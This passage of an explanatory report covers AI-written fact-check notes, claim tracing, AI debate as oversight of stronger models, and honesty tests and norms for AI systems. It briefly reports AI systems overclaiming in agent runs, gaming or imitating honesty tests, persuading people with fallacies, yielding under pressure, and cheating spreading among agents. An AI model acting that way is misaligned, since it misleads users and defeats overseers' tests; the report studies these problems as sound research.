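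The best evidence on accuracy is encouraging but old, and it covers only human notes on one topic with plenty of authoritative sources. A 2024 study by Allen and others, cited by Miller and colleagues, found that 97 percent of the notes it examined about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. For AI notes, the evidence is indirect. Li and Bakker found that their AI writer cited somewhat more reliable news sources than people did. Critical raters called its notes incorrect about as often as human notes (24 and 23 percent of the time). The obvious next step is for experts to check a random sample of AI and human notes, including notes on contested subjects, without knowing who wrote each one.

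A proposed note can mislead people even if raters never approve it. In October 2025, one wrongly said that an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. X never showed the note publicly, but contributors could see the draft, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on screenshots of it, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025).

Accuracy also depends on people outside the program. R Street found that AI notes often cite Reuters, the BBC and fact-checking sites such as Snopes. Meta stopped paying for independent fact-checks in the United States in 2025, and in September 2026 it began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries as a step towards replacing fact-checkers there. Professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) liked the wider coverage of community notes but worried about uneven quality, bias and slow publication. Their jobs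 are at stake, but they are right that the two systems are hard to separate. An AI writer that relies on published fact-checks will have less to cite if platforms stop funding fact-checkers.

### Effects on how far false claims spread

Notes reduce the spread of the posts they are attached to. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared, and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62 percent on average and roughly doubled the odds that users deleted their misleading posts. Both studies examined notes written by humans, but readers would probably react similarly to an accurate AI note.

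The effect on misinformation as a whole is much smaller, because most misleading posts never get a note and the rest get one late. Laprevotte cites research showing that notes have typically appeared after about 80 percent of a post's engagement. If a note then cuts the remaining 20 percent by 46 percent, it prevents about 9 percent of the total. If it appeared when half the engagement was still to come, it would prevent 23 percent.

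AI writers can speed up the first step, proposing a note. Some posts reach the Community Writer within nine minutes, and when it and another writer both propose notes on a post, its note comes first 60 percent of the time. But in R Street's data, notes that received a verdict took a median of about six hours to get it, whether a person or an AI system wrote them. X could shorten that wait by alerting raters from both sides as soon as a note appears on a fast-spreading post.

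## Testing a claim by tracing its sources and arguing both sides

Suppose a newsletter reports that people judge medical claims 10 percent more accurately after two AI systems have argued both sides, and a company offers to sell a hospital such a system. Before spending the money, the hospital committee needs to know how strong the evidence is. It could trace the newsletter's claim back to the original data. It could also ask two AI systems to argue for and against the purchase.

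### Tools for checking what people write

Forethought is a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. Its *Design Sketches* (2025) describes four tools for checking what people write and a fifth for testing the honesty of AI systems.

Context notes would extend X's Community Notes to the whole internet. One AI system would write a short note about a doubtful claim, with a longer sourced report behind it. Another would predict whether most of the page's readers, whatever their views, would find the note helpful. If it predicted that they would, the browser would show the note at once, and readers' ratings would later confirm or correct the prediction. This would be faster than waiting for ratings before showing a note, as X does, but it would move power from the raters to whoever trains the prediction model.

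Rhetoric highlighting would flag smaller problems, such as selective quotation, loaded language or buried assumptions. To find them, the software would split a text into its stated and implied claims and fetch the relevant passages from any works the text cites. It would then underline the worst cases and explain each in a line. Writers could run the same check before publishing.

Reliability tracking would assess people and organisations. For a public figure, it would collect past statements and sort a sample into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would then compare the factual claims with primary sources, the predictions with what happened and the promises with what the person did.

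Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and how it changed. A provenance tracer would break a document into single claims and follow each one's citations back to the original data, inferring likely links where the author left them out. It would score every link, checking for conflicts of interest and circular citations. A public database would store the results, and users could endorse or dispute individual links.

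The table gives Forethought's cost estimates. Its last column combines risks that Forethought mentions with others that follow from the designs.

| Tool | What the reader sees | Rough cost at late-2025 prices | Likely abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context notes | A short card beside a doubtful claim | $0.01 to $0.10 per short post | The owner tunes the predictions to favour notes it likes |
| Rhetoric highlighting | Underlined phrases with brief explanations | $1 to hundreds of dollars per hour of reading | The owner flags only its opponents, or writers learn to manipulate readers without triggering a flag |
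| Reliability tracking | Scores for facts, predictions and promises | Cents to hundreds of dollars per person assessed | Public figures delete failed predictions or say only safe things |
| Provenance tracing | A tree of the sources behind a claim | No estimate, but high for full coverage | Authors cite one another to raise their scores |

Rhetoric highlighting is expensive because the software examines every sentence. Forethought assumes that a person reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences per page, and that the software queries a model five times per sentence. At 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per query, that comes to 3 million tokens an hour. The cost matters much less if thousands of readers share one analysis, or if a large budget depends on the report.

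Errors in provenance tracing also build up along the chain. If the software gets each link right 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it traces a five-link chain correctly only 77 percent of the time.

### Following the newsletter's claim to its data

The newsletter's claim is invented, but it cites a real paper, and a careful person can trace it in five steps.

1. The source is *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025). In their summary, they write that debate outperformed a single AI adviser by 10 percent overall. The newsletter left out the adviser, so its readers will assume a comparison with people judging alone.
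2. The results section gives the two figures behind that number. People were right 70.1 percent of the time after a debate and 60.0 percent after a session with the adviser, so the gap is 10 percentage points.
3. People also judged each claim before they heard from any AI. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent in the debate sessions, a gain of 6.9 points, and slipped from 61.4 to 60.0 in the adviser sessions.
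4. The researchers chose the adviser's side at random. It argued for the wrong answer in 230 of its 448 sessions, which helps explain why it did so badly.
5. The data come from 68 people, all judging claims about COVID-19. The correct answers come from an existing dataset whose compilers had experts check each claim against scientific articles.

A fair version of the claim would be that people judged COVID-19 claims correctly 63 percent of the time before an AI debate and 70 percent afterwards. The newsletter cites a real paper and the 10 percent figure appears in it, so a tool that checked only those two things would have approved the original wording. It was more useful to find out what the 10 percent compared.

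### What works in 2026

AI-written context notes are in daily use, but mainly on social media. Scientists have a format for tying single claims to their sources, called nanopublications, and *Provenance-Driven Nanopublications* (Menotti, Marchesin and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for claims with several sources. The research tool Lacuna links a claim in an AI answer to a page about its source, and from there to the original paper, dataset or code. Its makers report that it did best in their own test of citations for survey articles, but it still did very poorly, with an F1 score of 0.052. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a tool finds most of the right sources and adds few wrong ones.

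Most of the rest is at an earlier stage. In late 2025, Forethought knew of prototypes for tracking reliability and detecting rhetoric, but of none that fit smoothly into everyday reading. W3C's *Call for Participation in AI Computed Provenance Community Group* invites people to help build an open "trust layer" for AI-driven science, so shared standards are still some way off. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered people $25,000 to $50,000 to spend 12 weeks on pilot tools. A public database that covers most claims people meet, with a score for every link, is still only an outline.

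In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested the central idea of showing people the evidence. They built an assistant that splits a sentence into factual claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They asked people to check sentences written by Google's Gemini models and varied how much of the assistant's work each person saw.

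On the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, people working alone were right 69.3 percent of the time, and those who saw only its search results and quotations were right 73.3 percent of the time. Adding its reasoning and verdict removed the benefit, because people did better when the assistant was right but worse when it was wrong. Quotations alone helped when the verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

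In a later round, when the pool of checkers had more practice, quotations no longer helped, and showing people everything, including the assistant's confidence, made them less accurate than they were when working alone. A hospital that buys such a tool should therefore test it again after a few months.

Access to evidence doesn't guarantee careful checking. In the experiment behind *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87 percent of participants used at least one fact-checking tool while searching for information with a chatbot, yet many relied on the chatbot too much. Some asked the same chatbot to check its own answer, and others stopped as soon as one other source agreed. News sites often copy one another, and a source that copied the original adds no new evidence by agreeing with it. A provenance tracer could help by showing when two articles rest on the same press release.

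### How AI debate works

Tracing can show what a source contains, but two people may still disagree about what follows from it. In an AI debate, two AI systems, usually copies of the same model, defend opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Irving and others proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A typical debate goes like this:

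1. Each system receives an answer to defend, and both write their opening arguments at the same time.
2. Each reads the other's argument and replies to it, usually for two more rounds. In some versions the judge can ask questions.
3. The judge picks an answer and states how confident she is.

The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. A system that defends a false savings figure for the night clinic has to keep its whole story consistent, while its opponent needs only one invoice that contradicts it. But the judge also has to understand why the invoice matters.

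Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in the same position as that judge. In an earlier experiment that the paper reviews, people judging consultancy sessions made many of their mistakes because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

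Early results were encouraging when debaters had information the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people about science-fiction stories that only the AI systems could read. The systems could quote from the stories, and software marked which quotations were genuine. People answered correctly 60 percent of the time without help, 78 percent with a single AI adviser and 88 percent with a debate between AI systems. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while a more persuasive single adviser made them less accurate.

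Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, then tried nine tasks, including mathematics and logic, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat the single adviser on every task. But compared with having the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, and the gain was small or absent on other tasks. When the adviser could choose which answer to defend, it was equally convincing to the judge whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one.

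### Debates with human judges

People already hold beliefs about most real disputes, but not about questions on an obscure story. Rahman and colleagues therefore recruited equal numbers of people with mainstream and sceptical views of COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten little-known technologies, such as supersonic aircraft, and ensured that about half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic.

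| Study | What people judged | Before or without AI | After one adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Questions about a hidden story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Claims about COVID-19 | 61.4% (adviser), 63.2% (debate) | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claims about little-known technologies | 51.3% (adviser), 41.3% (debate) | 48.8% | 57.6% |

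In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate mainly stopped people from abandoning correct answers. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9 percent of adviser sessions and 8.6 percent of debates. They were 15.2 points more accurate after a debate than after a session with the adviser. For sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues' result is harder to interpret. Their debate group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so some of its rise might have happened anyway, and it finished only slightly above 50 percent. Gains were larger when they combined several judges' answers after the debate and gave more weight to confident judges, which raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting judges discuss the debate among themselves added nothing. These results fit the earlier evidence for combining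 separate judgements.

Both studies also made the single adviser wrong about half the time, much more often than a good AI system is on most questions. Rahman and colleagues' figures allow a rough correction. People ended up right in 84 percent of sessions when the adviser defended the right answer and in 37 percent when it defended the wrong one. If an adviser is right in a share p of cases, people should therefore be right in about 37 + 47p percent of them. That equals debate's 70 percent when p is about 0.7, so people would be right more often with any adviser more accurate than that than with debate, if they responded to it in the same way.

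This is only a rough guide, because real mistakes may be harder to spot than positions a researcher assigns. It still suggests debate is most useful on questions where the AI is unreliable, or where someone may have built it to mislead. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a fairer comparison, in which the adviser doesn't have to defend falsehoods, but its judges are AI models.

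Debate can also reward style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue about who was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. In some debates, one side padded its speeches, used jargon, slipped in fallacies or repeated an early framing of the case. Among 369 judges, these tricks moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, enough to turn an even split into roughly 59 to 41. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the tricks had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates.

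Judges were also much more accurate when the truthful side spoke first. The study used only four stories, with a fixed speaking order in each, so differences between the stories may explain part of this difference in accuracy. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence did better than the rest. They may have been more careful, but a committee loses little by asking its members to name the evidence that decided their vote.

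In other settings, debate made no difference. Jain and colleagues showed some fact-checkers two opposing cases, each with evidence and a verdict, but this group did no better than fact-checkers working alone. Replacing the human judge with an AI model is risky. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models are well behind the best models of late 2026.

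### Why adoption may be harder than construction

A good checking tool helps only if people want accurate answers, trust the tool, and can tell it from a biased one. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that meeting these conditions will become the main difficulty as AI does more of the work of building software. Anyone with enough computing power, including people who want to mislead, will then be able to build a strong tool quickly.

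People want accuracy less often than designers might hope. They often repeat a claim to show which side they are on, and then they have little use for a tool that corrects their own side. Feeling threatened can make people cling more to their group. A flood of fake material can also do harm without convincing anyone, if people decide that finding the truth is hopeless and stop trying. Tools that make checking easy might reverse this, but the people who most need them may be the last to install them.

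Forethought suggests that platforms and browsers could build the tools in, so that nobody has to seek them out. It also suggests that experts could use them on everyone else's behalf, much as most people benefit from weather satellites without looking at the data. In a hospital, the librarian could trace the claims in papers that go to committees, and the other members would need to read only the result.

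People can come to trust the wrong tool. Forethought warns of "trust lock-in", where trust in an early tool attracts users, and its wider use builds more trust, until better rivals can't displace it. A company could make this worse by having its tool recommend itself. Accurate information makes it easier to recognise a better tool, but people who rely on a biased tool may use it to judge its rivals. These loops can break, since a user who loses money on bad advice has a reason to switch, but many false beliefs never harm the people who hold them.

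Experience alone may not teach people which tools deserve trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the reliable assistant persuaded them 38 percent of the time and the unreliable one 48 percent.

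Regular users have far more than five short conversations, but more use won't help if they never learn the right answers. Forethought calls this the problem of ground truth. A forecasting tool can build a record that anyone can check, but a tool that claims to clarify moral or strategic questions can't. Its makers may therefore unknowingly train it to satisfy users instead of informing them.

Forethought's main remedy is openness, so that outsiders can inspect how a tool reached its verdicts and measure how it behaves. It also suggests that organisations without the money to build these tools could publish tests of them. Both ideas are sensible, though people would still have to trust the testers. Forethought's case for promoting early versions is weaker. It argues that some tool will get the advantage of being first anyway, but that doesn't help if the first one is mediocre and hard to replace.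 A hospital can protect itself with a short contract and the right to take its records elsewhere. It can also supply the missing feedback by testing the tool on 50 claims that experts have already settled, including some whose answers would embarrass the seller.

### When to trace, when to debate and when to do neither

Checking a claim is worthwhile when it has a reasonable chance of changing an important decision. If tracing a claim has a 10 percent chance of stopping the hospital from wasting $20,000, the committee should be willing to spend up to $2,000 on the tracing. For a $50 subscription, the same chance is worth $5, less than the value of ten minutes of most people's time.

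Tracing is the better choice when a claim depends on a source that somebody can open. The committee should start by asking what the researchers measured and what they compared it with, the two questions that exposed the newsletter's mistake. It can stop once it finds an error large enough to change the decision. An AI tool can speed this up by fetching the relevant passages, but committee members should read them before they see the tool's conclusion.

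A debate makes more sense when the sources are known but people disagree about what they imply, and when the debaters can study more material than the judges have time to read. The experiments suggest some rules for running one:

- Both sides get the same word limit, and software checks every quotation.
- Half the judges read one side first and half read the other.
- Judges record a view before and after the debate, name the evidence that decided it, and vote without further discussion.

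A session in Rahman and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes, so a committee of six would spend over an hour of staff time on a single claim.

Neither method helps much when the decision is easy to reverse, or when people agree on the facts but differ over what they value, as they may about the night clinic. Sometimes a direct test also takes less effort than an argument. Tracing the newsletter's claim takes a few minutes and shows that the evidence comes from COVID-19 claims and an AI model, GPT-4o, that is now far out of date. The company's AI systems could debate the purchase at length, but the committee would learn more by trying the product on those 50 settled claims.

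## Setting norms for AI systems and the people who rely on them

Suppose the hospital buys an AI system that did well on the 50 settled claims. Staff will ask it thousands of questions that no expert has settled, and a test before the purchase can't show how staff will use the answers. The hospital therefore needs norms for the system and for the people who use it. To choose them well, it has to know which harms it wants to prevent.

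Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, describe three harms. AI can persuade and manipulate people. People can hand their thinking over to it, which psychologists call cognitive offloading. People and AI systems can also draw on each other's output until both work from a narrower range of ideas. Yang and colleagues expect these harms to make one another worse. For example, a doctor who no longer forms her own diagnoses is easier to persuade, and what she then writes in the patient's notes becomes evidence for the system's next answer.

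### How AI can weaken a group's reasoning

Some persuasion is deliberate deception. In January 2024, days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, automated phone calls imitating Joe Biden's voice urged voters to "save their vote" for November. The calls reached an estimated 25,000 voters, but the estimate does not measure how many stayed home. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) uses the case to show how cheap such deception has become.

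AI systems can also change people's minds without impersonating anyone. Enríquez and colleagues cite research in which talking with an AI system shifted voters' preferences on contested issues. Jones and colleagues found that a system doesn't have to be right to persuade people who never learned the correct answers.

Offloading is harder to judge, because much of it is harmless. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) distinguishes assisted offloading, in which the AI system supplies reasons that the user weighs, from automated offloading, in which the user adopts its conclusion. A doctor who asks for the case for and against a blood clot is using assisted offloading, while one who copies the top diagnosis into the notes is using automated offloading. The damage also depends on how far the belief spreads. A wrong belief about one patient's rash may affect nothing else, but one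 about how a drug works can distort many later decisions.

Surveys link frequent AI use to weaker critical thinking. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a survey by Gerlich in which cognitive offloading statistically accounted for part of the link. But the link could also arise because people who dislike effortful thinking use AI more. Randomised trials can rule out that explanation. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a series of trials in which AI help made people less persistent and worse at working alone. Trials can still miss slower effects, since a professional's skills may take years to fade.

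Feedback loops begin when AI systems take in text that AI has written. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9 percent of newly published US news articles. They imagine an AI agent that finds a fictional story about a company's collapse and reports it as news, which other agents then repeat. The same could happen with an allergy recorded by mistake in a hospital, which would look well documented once three AI summaries had copied it from one another.

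Yang and colleagues conclude that such loops are already making ideas more alike. Habermolt's delegates and Jang and colleagues' simulated Koreans also expressed uniform opinions, but AI systems wrote those opinions, so they are weaker evidence that people who use AI come to think alike.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn, however, that private conversations with a flattering assistant can harden a user's existing views. A town's residents could therefore write in the same style and cite the same arguments, yet be more firmly divided about the night clinic than before.

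### What to require of AI systems

Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research propose three requirements for AI systems that pursue knowledge with little supervision and shape what people believe. Such a system should be demonstrably competent, make claims that are open to refutation, and behave as an honest and careful person would.

Marchal and colleagues want experts to test a system's competence against thresholds agreed before deployment, using the work it will actually do and not just general exams. The system should be able to distinguish established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and to explain why experts disagree when they do. It should also keep its knowledge consistent as the world changes. If it receives news that a new pope has taken office, it should revise what it says about the Church's likely positions. If a hospital's system receives a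 new dosing guideline, it should revise all advice that depended on the old one.

An AI system should be able to state the evidence it used, how it weighed conflicting findings, and what would change its conclusion, so that people can refute its claims if they are wrong. A doctor who is told only that a clot is likely has little to test. The system should add that it based this conclusion on the patient's chest pain and long flight, and that a clear scan would rule out a clot, so that she knows to order a scan next.

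Marchal and colleagues acknowledge two difficulties with this. A model's account of its reasoning may be a plausible story produced after reaching the answer. People also tend to skip long explanations, or to trust a system more merely because it offers one. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment fits this concern, since quotations helped people until the assistant added its reasoning and verdict. A hospital should probably put more weight on the evidence and the condition for changing the conclusion, which staff can check, than on the system's account of its reasoning.

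The third requirement covers truthfulness, honesty about the limits of one's knowledge, and willingness to revise beliefs. Marchal and colleagues also want systems to support people's reasoning without replacing it. For example, a system given a student's notes might ask what she thinks of the structure before offering to write the essay.

Users may find this annoying. Someone who wants to explore the flat-Earth theory may not want a lecture on the evidence against it, but a long, neutral account could make the theory seem respectable. Marchal and colleagues suggest that the system include the wider context by default and let the user direct the conversation, with a few fixed limits, such as on incitement to violence. This is sensible for a curious adult, but a busy doctor may reasonably want only the dose, so a hospital might reserve the questions for training and less urgent decisions.

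### Turning a norm into a test

"Be honest" is too vague to enforce. Forethought proposes a public set of tests for what it calls epistemic virtues, with rankings that journalists could use to compare models. Its most demanding test is for a "pedantic mode", in which a model should avoid statements that are even ambiguously misleading. It would work in three steps:

1. The model answers a question.
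2. Software extracts every claim that a careful reader could reasonably take from the answer, including implied ones.
3. The software checks each claim against sources. The model gains points for clear, accurate wording and loses them for anything that a reader could take to mean something false.

Suppose a hospital admits 5 percent of the patients who visit its night clinic and 10 percent of those who go to the emergency department. An AI system writes, "Patients who used the night clinic were half as likely to be admitted." The sentence is true and would pass an ordinary fact-check, but a careful reader could conclude that the clinic prevents admissions, when sicker people may just choose the emergency department. A pedantic answer would give both percentages and add that the two groups may not have been equally ill.

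Deciding what a careful reader could reasonably infer is the hard part of this test. If a language model decides, the test will miss any inference the model misses. A system could also pass by saying almost nothing, so Forethought would combine this test with others. The last column of the table below lists loopholes that follow from the designs.

| Quality | Test | How a model could pass without it |
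|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to the user over the developer | Swap the companies' names in otherwise identical cases and compare the verdicts | Give every company the same bland verdict |
| Resistance to flattery | Change the opinion that the user seems to hold | Ignore users' good arguments along with their bad ones |
| Calibration | Score its probabilities, for example with the Brier score | Give every case the average probability |
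| Clarity | Penalise hedging that hides a commitment | Sound definite when the evidence is thin |
| Precision | Check every claim a reader could infer | Stick to trivial statements |

Flip tests, which swap one detail, measure only consistency. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) makes this point about moral judgements. A model may give the same verdict whichever option comes first and still side with whoever is telling the story. In the study, models trained with self-generated rewards to argue about moral dilemmas became more decisive but also easier to sway.

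Ordinary accuracy tests can reward dishonesty. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. One guesses on the other 40 and gets 10 right, so it scores 70. The other responds "I don't know" to those 40 and scores 60. If the test deducts a point for each wrong answer, the guesser's score falls to 40 and the honest model's stays at 60. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) addresses this problem with a combined measure of whether a model declines to answer when it should, avoids unhedged false statements, and states confidence that matches how often it is right.

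Testing an AI agent's honesty also requires a record of what it did. *K-Bench* (2026) gave three judges such a record for 1,602 runs in which agents handled real scientific requests. The most common fault was overclaiming, which the judges marked in 31.4 percent of their assessments. But they often disagreed. At least one judge saw overclaiming in 54.4 percent of runs, while all three saw it in 12.9 percent. A developer could therefore report a rate about a quarter of a critic's from the same data.

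Models may also stop behaving honestly under pressure. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tested models with philosophical challenges, such as attacks on their authority or identity, and found that a model that withstood ordinary disagreement could still give in to these challenges. No single remedy worked across all the models and types of pressure.

Any fixed test will lose some of its value once developers train models to pass it. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) argues that a system with the desired quality and one that has learned to imitate it can look identical in the test and differ only outside it. Forethought suggests changing the test methods from time to time. A hospital can also add a few questions of its own that developers have never seen.

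### What developers promise

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave and ranks instructions by authority. Since September 2025, the order has been root, system, developer, user and guideline, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation, but OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the user and guideline levels as defaults that users or developers can change.

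The level of the honesty rules therefore matters. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic" were user-level rules in the February 2025 version. A user can have good reason to suspend such a rule, as when a medical student wants to practise on a simulated patient who lies about his drinking. It would be more worrying if a company switched the rule off in a product without telling users.

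OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* addresses independent thinking through a principle called "Seek the truth together", under which models should leave decisions to users and not steer them towards an agenda. An update in August 2026 clarified how models should respond to false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes are relevant to the harms above, because a model that accepts a false premise helps its user build on it.

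OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents these as aims. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models comply with the spec. The tests are more useful than a promise alone, but OpenAI designs them, and it also writes the rules and sells the models.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is the counterpart to OpenAI's Model Spec. A hospital comparing the two companies should ask whether honesty is a fixed rule or a default in each document, who can override it, and whether outsiders have tested the models against it.

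### Norms for users and organisations

Even if an AI system were perfectly honest, it would still be unclear how much its users need to understand. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) starts from the fact that everyone depends on knowledge they can't justify themselves. Commuters, for example, cross a bridge without checking the engineer's equations. This is safe as long as the engineers understand why their standards work and can revise them. If the engineers also begin to accept answers they can't explain, nobody will be able to tell when a standard is wrong.

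The paper predicts that better AI will make this worse, because people have less reason to think a problem through when a system is more reliable. Its claim that language models only pass on what people have already worked out is out of date. But the argument for keeping some human understanding still holds, because someone has to recognise when a system has failed.

The paper proposes norms at three levels. Individuals would learn what AI systems do well and badly, and practise resisting the quick answer when they need to understand something. Institutions such as libraries and employers would publish guidance and build social approval for good habits. Binding rules would cover the rest, through legislation, bans within organisations, or limits built into the models. The paper recommends caution with laws and argues that the case for them is strongest in sensitive settings such as schools.

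For the hospital's doctors, the individual norms might be these:

- **Form a view first.** Write down a diagnosis before opening the system's list, as in the private recording described earlier.
- **Check what matters.** Trace any claim that would change the treatment, and let trivial ones go.
- **Keep skills in use.** Handle some cases without AI. A doctor who reads 50 scans a week could read five of them alone, with a colleague or the system checking them afterwards.

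Staff on a busy ward probably won't sustain such habits through willpower alone. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) cites research in which people accepted wrong AI suggestions until designers added deliberate friction, such as a prompt to reflect before accepting. Enríquez and colleagues also recommend making AI help optional and offering several options instead of one recommendation. Staff will click through the friction if there is too much of it, so the hospital should save it for decisions that are hard to reverse.

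The hospital has to do what individuals can't, such as labelling AI contributions so that readers know whether three notes come from three people or from one system. A good label also names whoever checked the text, because "AI-generated" alone doesn't show that a note is wrong or that anyone has read it. Marchal and colleagues warn that detailed records of who wrote what can be used for surveillance, so the hospital should limit who sees them and for what purpose.

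Keeping objections next to the decision they concern can preserve dissent, because an AI summary can't omit or soften them there. This applies to agents as well, because cheating spread quickly in Vaid's experiments once a shared record showed it had been accepted.

Marchal and colleagues also propose "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have vetted. Libraries and universities would maintain them as a reference for people and AI systems. The hospital could similarly keep an archive of original test results and confirmed diagnoses that no AI summary can overwrite. If the mistaken allergy appeared in a summary, staff could look for the original test.

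Such an archive protects evidence but not doctors' skills. To protect those, the hospital needs to have doctors sometimes work without AI, such as in a weekly case conference where they reason aloud from the notes. It should track their unaided accuracy before assuming that one meeting a week is enough.

### Who sets the standard, and what makes it hold

When a government buys an AI model, it also gets the developer's judgements about what the model should say. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that this moves authority over values from elected officials to companies. OpenAI has used public input to revise its Model Spec, but it still decides what to adopt. Marchal and colleagues want experts, educators and community representatives to help set standards, including how much error to tolerate in fields such as medicine and law.

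Separating standards of accuracy from value judgments resolves some of this dispute. If events that a system calls 90 percent likely happen only 60 percent of the time, the system is overconfident, whatever anyone's values. But patients should have a say in how many missed clots a hospital accepts to avoid needless scans, because that depends on values.

A shared standard could also make thinking more uniform. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that the training that makes models safe and agreeable can narrow the range of opinions they express. Because standards differ, Marchal and colleagues seek agreement mainly on procedure, so that systems are transparent, accountable and open to revision. This helps, but procedures also favor some kinds of knowledge over others. A rule that every claim needs a published source would exclude knowledge that communities pass on by word of mouth, and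 in a hospital it would exclude much of what patients report about their own illness. The rule should require a system to state what kind of evidence it has, and should accept more than one kind.

Commercial pressure may be the hardest problem. Forethought points out that companies may profit more from keeping people engaged than from helping them, and could later profit from subtly shifting their opinions. OpenAI's release notes show smaller pressures. In January 2026, the company shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on its two quicker settings because users preferred faster responses. It also shortened a setting meant for harder problems by mistake, and restored it on February 4. In March, it reduced "teaser-style phrasing" in one model, such as "You'll never believe…".

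OpenAI corrected both without a law requiring it to, which is some evidence that voluntary norms can work. But users can see a teaser and may notice a hasty answer. They are much less likely to notice a slight bias spread across a thousand reasonable-sounding replies. Voluntary norms therefore work least well against this kind of manipulation, which matters most, so it has the strongest case for outside testing and binding rules.

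Forethought concedes that few people will look up a model's honesty score before asking it a question, but large buyers can do it for them. For example, a hospital could make payment conditional on advance notice of changes to the model, and rerun its private test questions after each change.

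## Reviewing and correcting research done by AI agents

A hospital can test an AI system on questions that experts have settled, but medicine also depends on research into open questions. Scientists check such research mainly through peer review, in which other researchers in the field read a paper before a journal or conference publishes it. AI agents can now search the literature, run analyses, and write and review papers. The rules of science developed around people, who work slowly and have careers to protect, so journals may need different rules for agents.

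### Why the present rules are under strain

Writing a paper used to take far longer than reviewing one, which limited how many papers reviewers received. That limit is weakening. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML, a large machine learning conference, received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. Some of that growth reflects the field's popularity, so submissions to a journal outside computing would be better evidence of AI's effect.

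Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, examined 6,957 submissions to the management journal *Organization Science*, using software that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. Submissions rose by 42 percent after the release of ChatGPT, and papers with AI-written text accounted for nearly all of the increase. (The "before" period in this comparison includes the first year after the release, so 42 percent is a rough figure.) Papers with a lot of AI text did badly:

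| Estimated AI text in the abstract | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 69.6% | 3.2% |

AI may not have made these papers worse. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same authors, the link between AI text and rejection was no longer statistically significant, so people who would have submitted weaker papers anyway may be more likely to use AI heavily. But editors still have to read enough of each paper to reject it.

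Publishing incentives also seem to matter. Some business schools had increased their publishing in a set of ranked journals after the ranking appeared in 2005. After ChatGPT's release, AI-heavy submissions from these schools rose more than those from matched schools that had responded less to the ranking. This is an indirect measure of incentives, but it suggests that universities that reward the number of papers published will produce more AI-heavy submissions.

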